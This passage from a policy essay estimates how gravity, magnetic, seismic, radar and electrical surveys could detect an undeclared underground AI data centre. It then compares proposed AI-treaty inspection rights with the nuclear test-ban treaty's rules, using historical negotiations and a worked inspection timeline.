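This is 100 microgals, a slight overestimate because the ends of the hall are farther from the gravimeter than its centre is. Treating the mass as a horizontal line of length L gives GM / (z√(z² + L²/4)), or about 90 microgals. At a depth of 300 metres the hall's shape hardly matters, and both formulas give about 11 microgals.

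These figures assume flat ground, uniform rock and an empty, unlined hall. A concrete lining half a metre thick, inside the same dimensions, would replace about a tenth of the missing mass. Access tunnels and cooling shafts would increase the missing mass. The calculation is more reliable than the one for an explosion cavity in one respect, because builders actually remove the rock.

The cavity from a 1-kiloton test, centred 183 metres down, produces a gravity anomaly of 7 microgals. The hall would produce one of 30 microgals at that depth, because its volume is about four times as large. Good field gravimeters are accurate to around 3–10 microgals, so a competent crew on level ground should easily detect the hall at a depth of 100 metres and might barely detect it at 300.

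The crew would have a much harder job if the data centre were under a mountain. For rock of 2,500 kilograms per cubic metre, a 10 per cent error in the assumed density produces a false signal of about 105 microgals for every 10 metres of height difference between stations. On a steep slope, this error could hide the signal from even the shallower hall.

Gravity surveys are also far too slow for searching a country. With the hall 100 metres underground, its anomaly is about 150 metres wide at half its peak, so the stations could be no more than about 100 metres apart. An area of 1,000 square kilometres would need 100,000 stations, which would take one crew between 1,250 and 3,125 days. France is about 550 times that size.

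### What each method could contribute

The table compares the hall with the cavity from a 1-kiloton test. It assumes that the hall contains 500 tonnes of steel in racks, pipes, transformers and reinforcement, and that one to ten tonnes of steel lie beside the explosion. For the resistivity estimate, the hall is treated as a sphere of the same volume. The radar figures are for fairly dry ground, with a conductivity of 1 millisiemens per metre.

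| Signal directly above | Test cavity, 183 m down | Hall, 100 m down | Hall, 300 m down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in gravity | 7 microgals | 90–100 microgals | 11 microgals |
| Magnetic field of the steel | 0.03 nanotesla | 10–100 nanotesla | 0.4–4 nanotesla |
| Change in apparent resistivity | 0.06% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Radar signal lost to absorption | 184 decibels | 101 decibels | 320 decibels |

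**Seismic methods.** Aftershock monitoring would not help inspectors find an underground data centre, because a properly supported hall does not collapse and set off a cluster of tremors. Cooling compressors and fans shake the ground, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that sensors have to be near the suspected site to use these signals.

Active seismic surveys are the best way to confirm the void. At Folkestone, a crew recorded echoes from the Channel Tunnel's two rail tunnels, 90 metres down. The roof of the shallower hall would be at almost the same depth and more than five times as wide as either tunnel. A flat roof should also return a stronger echo than the curved top of an explosion cavity. The image would be less sharp in hard rock, where seismic wavelengths are longer.

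S waves cannot cross air, so the echoes would show the hall's roof but not its floor. A gravity survey could supply the height. If the echoes outlined a roof of 100 by 40 metres and the gravity survey gave a missing mass of 150,000 tonnes, the hall would be about 15 metres high.

Resonance seismometry is less certain to detect the hall, but it might. Background vibration revealed the Great Cavern in Hungary, which is narrower and slightly shallower than the hall.

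**Magnetic surveys.** A data centre differs from a nuclear test most in its magnetic field. The steel beside a deep explosion is undetectable, but a hall full of equipment contains far more steel. A helicopter 50 metres above the ground would be 150 metres from the centre of the shallower hall and would measure a field of 3 to 30 nanotesla from it. Magnetic surveys also cover ground faster than any other survey, so they are the only geophysical method with much chance of finding the hall without a prior lead.

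That chance is still modest. The estimate treats the steel as one compact magnet, and steel spread over 100 metres would produce a weaker field. Volcanic rock, a factory or a railway could mask this field. An older magnetic map would help a lot, because the geology would not have changed but the steel might be new.

**Radar and electrical methods.** Radar cannot reach the hall except in unusually dry rock, but it could show pipes, cable ducts or a shallow stretch of access tunnel. Resistivity tomography would probably miss the hall too, since a change of 1.4 per cent is below the error limits crews set in their field tests. Steel mesh touching the rock could make the hall look conductive instead of resistive.

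An access tunnel is a better target. Resistivity tomography could detect one 6 metres wide and centred 20 metres down, and the same tunnel would reduce gravity above it by 47 microgals. Electromagnetic instruments could also trace a buried power cable. Crews normally filter out the hum of power lines, but here it would be a clue to the data centre's 32-megawatt supply.

Inspectors would therefore do better to start from an entrance, a cable or a cooling outlet and work inwards than to look for the hall first. The gravity crew in Jordan took a similar approach, starting from a locked door and surveying the hill above it.

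### Where the suspicion would come from

Data centres and chips are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Physical searches must therefore focus on them. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judge underground sites a more likely way to evade an agreement than seabed sites, so some of the searching should be underground.

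Koopmanschap and Barten describe geophysical sensing as a tool for confirming a site rather than searching for one, though they think it is especially helpful underground, where cameras fail. The calculations above support them, although aerial magnetic surveys are a partial exception. Inspectors would usually have to learn the data centre's location by other means.

Satellites are good at detecting large data centres on the surface. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI finds them through news reports, satellite images and its own earlier work, then studies permits and company disclosures. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. They cite an image classifier that found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. This is a single analysis, and because it relied on the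 cooling equipment outside ordinary buildings, it is weak evidence about whether satellites could detect a hall under rock.

Electricity records could help inspectors find a hidden hall. Parshall estimates that only about fifty American industrial sites use so much power that another 32 megawatts might go unnoticed. Inspectors could visit all of them. However, the estimate covers only the United States, and the study excludes off-grid power.

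Sales records can also help trace chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, more optimistically estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If that rate applied to the 20.2 million, about 300,000 would remain missing, enough to fill 15 halls of the size in the example. A million chips would fill 50 such halls.

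The hidden chips could be spread across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that developers will be able to split a training run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, which they consider too little to reveal it. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on a search for secret data centres. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, likewise assume that an agreement would have to cover small sites as well as large ones.

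Smaller sites are also harder to detect geophysically. With the same ceiling height and floor space per chip, a hall for 5,000 H100s would produce 25 microgals at a depth of 100 metres and less than 3 at 300 metres. One draft agreement that Parshall analyses would require clusters of 16 or more H100s to be registered. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers. A room 5 metres square and 3 metres high, centred only 20 metres down, would produce about 3 microgals, roughly the error of a good gravimeter. Geophysics could help to enforce a limit on very large sites, but it would be almost useless for enforcing a limit of 16 chips.

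*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement to stronger methods such as whistleblower programmes, because inspectors would struggle to find a well-hidden site. That seems right for a search of a whole country.

This objection is weaker at a data centre that the state has already declared. Baker and colleagues suggest checking a facility's design during construction, as nuclear inspectors do, to make sure it has no hidden rooms. Gravity and seismic surveys would suit this job much better than a blind search, because the inspectors would have building plans. They could calculate the signal they expected and look for any void the plans did not show. The trials over known caves and tunnels are fairly good evidence for this use, because the analysts there also knew what should be underground.

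### Telling a data centre from any other hall

Even if every method works and the team maps a hall of exactly the right size, the hall could be part of a mine, a military bunker or a metro station. In Gjøvik, Norway, a cavern 61 metres wide contains an ice-hockey arena. Underground hydropower stations are particularly easy to mistake for data centres because they combine a large hall with heavy steel machinery, high-voltage cables and a lot of flowing water. Scher and Thiergart warn that geophysical methods may not, on their own, distinguish data centres from other underground construction.

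A gravimeter could not show whether the hall was in use. A thousand tonnes of equipment 100 metres down would increase gravity by only 0.7 microgals, less than the error of a good survey. A magnetic survey might show that the hall contained a lot of steel, but the steel could be in turbines or servers.

These surveys also could not show what the chips were computing. The same servers could train a forbidden model and then forecast the weather without any change in the hall's shape or mass. Harack and colleagues say more generally that outside observation can reveal the broad outline of a state's investments in computing and power but not the details of its computations.

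Inspectors who entered the hall could see whether it held servers or turbines. If they found servers, they could count the chips and check their identification numbers against a register. An empty hall would be harder to interpret, because inspectors could not see what had been there a month earlier.

Inspectors can use power records to check the chip count. Parshall allows about 1 kilowatt for each H100 and its share of the server, plus 30 to 110 per cent for cooling. A steady draw of 32 megawatts would therefore be consistent with about 15,000 to 25,000 H100s. That range is too wide to verify an exact declaration, but inspectors who had counted only 8,000 chips would have good reason to keep looking. Scher and Thiergart caution that this calculation becomes difficult where a site mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

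The rhythm of a site's electricity use can also distinguish training a model from running a trained one, according to research by Kimpson and colleagues that Parshall cites. To check a more specific claim, such as which model the chips had trained, inspectors could rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results.

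## Inspection rights for an AI agreement

Surveys from the surface cannot show whether an underground hall contains AI chips or turbines. An AI agreement would therefore have to give inspectors the legal right to arrive quickly, survey the ground and go inside. Several groups have drafted or sketched inspection rights since 2025. Most of their proposals include inspections of suspected sites, but none appears to give inspectors an explicit right to conduct geophysical surveys. The test-ban treaty (CTBT) does, although its timetable and protected zones would help a state hide a data centre.

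### Current proposals

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, has the most specific wording. It accompanies a 2025 book arguing that AI far more capable than people would lead to human extinction. The draft describes itself as illustrative and acknowledges that its writers are not experts in international law. Article X would let a new international agency inspect a suspected site on "credible information about dangerous AI activities" if a majority of the agency's council agreed. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the agency's call. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused would both have to approve the inspectors, and no state would have to accept more than 20 of these challenge inspections a year.

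The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of such AI, published a revised version in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections, but requires the consensus of the council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Article X does not stop an accused member from voting, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of itself. The draft also forbids "deliberate concealment measures" that hinder other states' satellites and sensors. A state that put an undeclared data centre under a mountain might break this rule regardless of how many chips the site held.

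Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari wrote *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, drawing on data about 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms-control treaties. They propose a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing, with inspections as a backstop. Some anomalies in computing would trigger an inspection automatically, without one state having to accuse another. The plan grew out of a two-day workshop in April 2026 and leaves most of the inspection rules open.

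The verification studies of 2025 discuss inspections in less legal detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* stresses that physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that an agreement may have to cover that work too. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats inspections as a later step. It would limit them to the largest clusters, where inspectors might check only randomly chosen chips or racks, to protect trade secrets. Such checks could work well at a declared data centre but would not help find a hidden one.

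Proposals for verifying an AI agreement rarely include geophysics. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found challenge inspections in six but geophysical detection in only one, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. That proposal lists it as a method for national intelligence agencies, not as a right for inspectors. An intelligence agency can buy satellite images of another country's military base, but it would need permission to carry a gravimeter across it.

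### The proposals and the test-ban treaty

The table compares the CTBT's rules with the two versions of the draft AI treaty and the Alva Myrdal Centre's plan. The CTBT's rules come from the text in CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2022), and the draft's entries on judging violations and on amendment come from MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the revised version.

| | CTBT | Draft AI treaty | Alva Myrdal Centre's plan |
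|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected nuclear explosion, with an estimated time and place | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | Anomaly, state's request or routine visit |
| Vote | 30 of 51 members; the accused cannot vote | Majority (first version) or consensus (revised version) | None for automatic triggers |
| Time to access | At work within 9 days of the request | 24 hours after the call for an inspection | Open |
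| Search area | Up to 1,000 square kilometres | A "suspected site" of no stated size | Open |
| Permitted instruments | Closed list | No list for challenge inspections | Grid, export and cloud data for monitoring; none named for inspections |
| Order of use | Most geophysics only after the initial period | None | Remote monitoring, then inspection |
| Protected sites | 4 square kilometres each, 50 in total | None defined; lighter checks at sensitive declared sites (revised version) | Open |
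| Who judges | Member states | The council | Open |
| Penalties for abuse | Costs; loss of the right to request inspections or to sit on the Council | None in Article X | Open |
| Ease of amendment | One opposing vote blocks a new technique | Technical body updates most methods, subject to veto; other changes by consensus | Continuous revision of inspection procedures |

As written, the draft AI treaty's inspection process is much faster than the test ban's, but the draft leaves out nearly everything that took the test-ban negotiators years to settle. Most of the missing provisions would require governments to choose between stronger inspections and protecting their secrets. Better instruments can make that choice easier but can't remove the need for it, as the first attempt at a comprehensive test ban showed.

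### Three inspections or seven

In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year after the United States suggested 20, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. The Soviet Union withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By early 1963 it was again willing to accept two or three, and the United States had come down to ten and then to seven.

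The two sides did exchange technical information. The U.S. State Department's *258. Editorial Note* records ten private meetings in January 1963, at which the Soviet delegates handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and the Americans proposed sites for automatic stations on Soviet territory. The Soviet side also gave the noise levels at the three sites it was offering. The exchanges did not settle the dispute, and the Soviet side ended the talks on 31 January.

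In April, the United States and Britain suggested about 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year, according to a press report from the time reproduced in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. On 15 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew even the Soviet offer of two or three (U.S. State Department, *338. Editorial Note*). The treaty the three countries signed that year left underground testing legal.

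Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The Americans could not agree among themselves on the number, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The U.S. government maintained that a state could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, but in March 1963 The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in seismology had made the government's insistence on inspections "appear unwarranted".

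Seismology could not settle the matter. Suppose that 50 events a year look suspicious and that inspectors choose among them at random. A secret test then has a 6 per cent chance of being inspected if there are three inspections a year, and 14 per cent if there are seven. If a state tests once a year for ten years, the chance that inspectors visit at least one of the sites is 46 per cent with three inspections a year and 78 per cent with seven. Better seismometers would raise both figures by ruling out more earthquakes. But an American president would still have had to judge whether 46 per cent was enough to deter cheating, and a Soviet leader whether a test ban was worth four more visits a year from possible spies.

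The two sides disagreed about how inspections would work as well as how many to allow. Any AI agreement will also have to settle how many to allow. The CTBT sets no annual quota, but no state has to accept two inspections at once, so a state could face about six a year if each lasts the full 60 days, and fewer than three if each runs to the maximum of 130. The draft AI treaty's limit of 20 is higher. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the number of medium and large data centres in the hundreds or thousands, and 20 inspections would cover only 2 per cent of 1,000 sites. The limit is reasonable only if other evidence has already narrowed the suspected sites to a few dozen.

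### Which instruments inspectors may bring

An AI agreement should be easier to update than the CTBT, as MIRI's revised draft would be. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the chemical-weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

But states have good reasons to want a closed list. A government that accepts a magnetometer near its missile silos has not agreed to an instrument that can map the silos. Daley adds that a state has to consider what a rival could infer from stored measurements using future software as well as today's. Companies have a similar worry about trade secrets, because detailed records of a data centre's power use could reveal how often a developer runs experiments.

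Article X of the draft agreement does not cover instruments, so the host could not know what equipment to expect, and the inspectors could not be sure theirs would be admitted. An approved list like the CTBT's protects both sides, because the host knows what equipment is on it and generally has to admit that equipment.

The agreement could sensibly compromise by naming gravity, magnetic, seismic, radar and electrical surveys from the start and making it fairly easy to add others. The CTBT's simplified procedure for technical changes would suit this, although under the CTBT it does not cover inspection techniques. A change takes effect in roughly a year if no state objects. If one does, the proposal goes to the conference of all member states instead of failing. A year may be too slow for methods of checking what chips are doing, which could have a separate, faster procedure, but it is quick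 enough for geophysics because the rock being surveyed does not change as AI advances.

### When surveys may begin

The CTBT makes inspectors wait up to 28 days for most geophysical surveys. That makes some sense for a nuclear test, because other traces fade sooner than the ones these surveys detect. Inspectors of a data centre would gain little from the wait, and the chips might be moved out before it ended.

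Military secrecy is the strongest reason for delay. A gravity or seismic survey of a base could show where its command post is and how much rock protects it, which would help anyone planning to bomb it. Inspectors could learn this even if the base contained no AI chips.

Daley proposes a principle called filterability, which holds that inspectors should learn whether the state has complied and as little else as possible, and that the host should be able to check what they keep. In a gravity survey, for example, a sealed computer could process the readings and report only whether any anomaly exceeded 25 microgals. That threshold would be just low enough to reveal a hall for 5,000 H100 chips at a depth of 100 metres. A bunker 10 metres square and 3 metres high, centred 20 metres down, would produce only about 12 microgals, so it would remain secret. But a large command post would exceed the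 threshold too. Daley also concedes that whether filtering can work against a determined state is still conjecture.

Filtering would therefore reduce the risk to the host but not remove it, so inspectors have a reason to try less intrusive steps first. These steps need only take a few days. Inspectors could look for warm water or air, trace power cables and ask the host to explain what they found. If the explanation was poor, they could begin surveys on the third or fourth day, in a small area around the best lead.

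### A vote or an automatic trigger

If inspections require a vote, a state with powerful allies may never be inspected. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that governments have historically avoided requesting formal challenge inspections when a great power protected the suspect. With automatic triggers, no government would have to accuse another. For example, inspectors would visit a region if it used far more electricity than its declared data centres and factories could explain.

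Some evidence suggests that states prefer to leave accusations to neutral bodies. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, reports that institutions conduct 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the Alva Myrdal Centre's data, although they account for only 21 per cent of all arrangements. The sample is small, and the figures do not show whether those inspections worked.

Few governments would accept automatically triggered inspections of their military bases by foreigners. False alarms would also be common. If the network monitored 5,000 large electricity users and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each year, it would trigger 50 inspections, more than twice the draft treaty's annual limit for one state. A rival might also feed the network false data to get inspectors into a particular base. Under the CTBT, a state can be punished for an abusive request, but no state would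 be responsible for an automatic one. A trigger based on grid data would also miss a data hall with its own generators.

An alarm could have more limited consequences, such as obliging the host to explain itself and to let inspectors check meters and cables at the edge of the site. Entry to a military base would still require a vote, in which the accused state should have no part. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which are much harder to block because they go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop them.

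MIRI's draft has a useful intermediate option, in which the council can propose an inspection based on its own analysts' findings, so no government has to make the accusation. But the consensus rule would cancel this advantage in the United States and China, where it matters most. The draft needs both countries to join, and each may insist on a veto. If so, the agreement would have to rely on each country's intelligence agencies to monitor the other country, and challenge inspections would mainly apply to the remaining members.

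### Protected zones

Under the CTBT, a restricted-access site can cover 4 square kilometres, enough for a whole data-centre campus. A hall for 20,000 H100s needs about a thousandth of that area. If the hall lay 100 metres below the centre of a square site, its gravity signal would fall from about 100 microgals directly above it to 0.1 microgals at the boundary, far too little to detect.

Inspectors could still gather evidence at the boundary, because heat and electricity have to cross it. If the hall discharged 32 megawatts of heat into a river flowing at 10 cubic metres a second, the water would warm by about 0.8 degrees, which inspectors could detect with thermometers upstream and downstream. They could also look for power cables entering the zone. But a power station or a steelworks gives off heat too, so the zone would still prevent a firm finding.

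A smaller zone would allow a much stronger gravity signal at its edge. For a square 200 metres across, the signal there would be about 35 microgals for a hall 100 metres down and 9 for one at 300 metres. The agreement would also need to limit how close together these zones could be, or a state could cover its base with them.

Generals would object that their secrets do not fit into squares 200 metres wide. This is often true of visible secrets such as aircraft and radar equipment, but the host could cover these, as the CTBT allows, and a gravimeter would work just as well beside them. The objection is stronger for underground secrets, because a cover cannot hide them from a gravimeter.

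Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. An agreement could make this a rule by banning large clusters of AI chips from any site that a state wants to protect. If inspectors found a cluster there, it would be a violation whatever the chips were doing. Armies that want their own data centres would dislike this rule. Scher and colleagues would instead let sensitive sites have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. They acknowledge that this unequal treatment may look unfair. The unequal treatment also gives a state a reason to call a data centre military.

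### Entering a void

Once a survey has revealed a hall, entering it is the quickest way to find out what is inside. The CTBT gives inspectors only a qualified right to enter, because the host has the final say on access. They also could not drill a hole and lower a camera, since the treaty allows drilling only to obtain radioactive samples.

A state could have an innocent reason to refuse. The hall might be a nuclear command post, and even a short visit could reveal its layout, its communications and how many people it could shelter. An inspector might also be a spy. Baker and colleagues suggest that states may trust a third party more than a rival's officials, although a third party would lack a major power's intelligence capabilities. One of their intermediate options is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. An agreement could extend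 this idea to visits by having two such people walk an agreed route past covered equipment.

The host could also offer other evidence first, such as power readings. A hall for 20,000 H100s would use about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including cooling. If sealed meters showed that the whole site drew less than 1 megawatt for a month, the site could not have been running more than about 600 H100s. Inspectors could then rule out large-scale training at a command post without going inside, provided that the meters covered every power source. They could not use the readings to enforce the draft treaty's rule that any cluster of more than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility.

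If the host refused both entry and meters, the agreement should attach a consequence to the refusal. Under the CTBT, inspectors only record it. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the lack of cooperation as a breach of procedure. The second option seems fairer to a state with an unrelated secret, but a state that cared more about its chips than its reputation might gladly accept being found in breach of procedure.

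Inspectors who enter a site can establish whether it holds chips, but they also need to know whether the state declared them. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) adapts the inventories that states submit to the International Atomic Energy Agency into lists of the hardware in each data centre. Krawec considers this hard to achieve in the near term because it requires a central body that can demand the lists. Without them, inspectors could count 20,000 chips at a site but not know whether the state had reported those chips at another address.

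One visit would not be enough, because a data hall that is empty during an inspection could be running again by the following week. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready for use now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

### One request under both sets of rules

Suppose satellite images show new cooling equipment beside a tunnel on a military base, and grid records show the base drawing an extra 32 megawatts. Another state suspects that the base has an undeclared hall, 100 metres underground, for 20,000 H100s, and requests an inspection.

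The CTBT would not allow this request, because its inspections are only for suspected nuclear explosions. The comparison therefore assumes an AI agreement that copies the CTBT's rules but lets the accuser name a suspected site instead of an explosion. The draft AI treaty sets no deadline for its council's decision, so the table uses the CTBT's four days.

| Day | CTBT rules | Draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
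| 0 | The accused state learns of the request within 6 hours | The council receives the request |
| 3 | The accused state's explanation is due | The council may ask for more information |
| 4 | The Council votes | The council calls for an inspection; officials may start watching the site |
| 5 | The team prepares to travel | The host must grant access |
| 6 | The team reaches the country | |
| 9 | Fieldwork begins, at the latest | |
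| 29 | The progress report is due | |
| 32 | Gravity, magnetic, seismic, radar and electrical surveys may begin | |
| 64 | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it | |

Under the CTBT's rules, the host would have more than eight days' warning. The hall would contain about 2,500 servers with eight chips each. Forty crews, each removing a server every half-hour, could empty it in 31 hours. If each server weighed 130 kilograms, 17 lorries could carry them all.

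From day 9, inspectors could photograph the cooling equipment and point infrared cameras at it from the ground. They might also record the vibration of pumps, but the host could object that the treaty allows passive seismic monitoring only for aftershocks. When they asked to enter the base, the commander would declare a restricted-access site around the tunnel. By day 32 the inspectors could use their gravimeters, but they would be unable to detect the hall from the boundary. They could argue that they needed to go inside, and the host could negotiate for weeks, as Maridia did over equipment in Jordan. On day 64, the Council might have a report of warm water, a large power supply and a refusal of access, but no evidence of chips.

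Under the draft AI treaty, inspectors would reach the base by day 5 if the treaty's council agreed and both governments had already approved enough inspectors. Under the revised version, the United States or China, if accused, could stop the inspection on day 4. Any other state would have to open the site, but it could admit the inspectors to a warehouse and deny that the tunnel led anywhere. Article X gives inspectors no explicit right to check this claim by running a seismic survey line over the hill.

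The 24-hour deadline starts only when the council calls for the inspection, so a state that heard about the request on day 0 could empty the hall by day 2, before officials were allowed to watch the exits. The most useful change to the draft would be to let officials watch the exits as soon as a request arrives.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for watching exits. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and monitored every truck that left. They were looking for something the size of a missile, whereas a server fits in the back of an estate car. Inspectors of a data centre on a working military base would therefore have to check almost every vehicle that left, and many hosts would find that harder to accept than a gravity survey.
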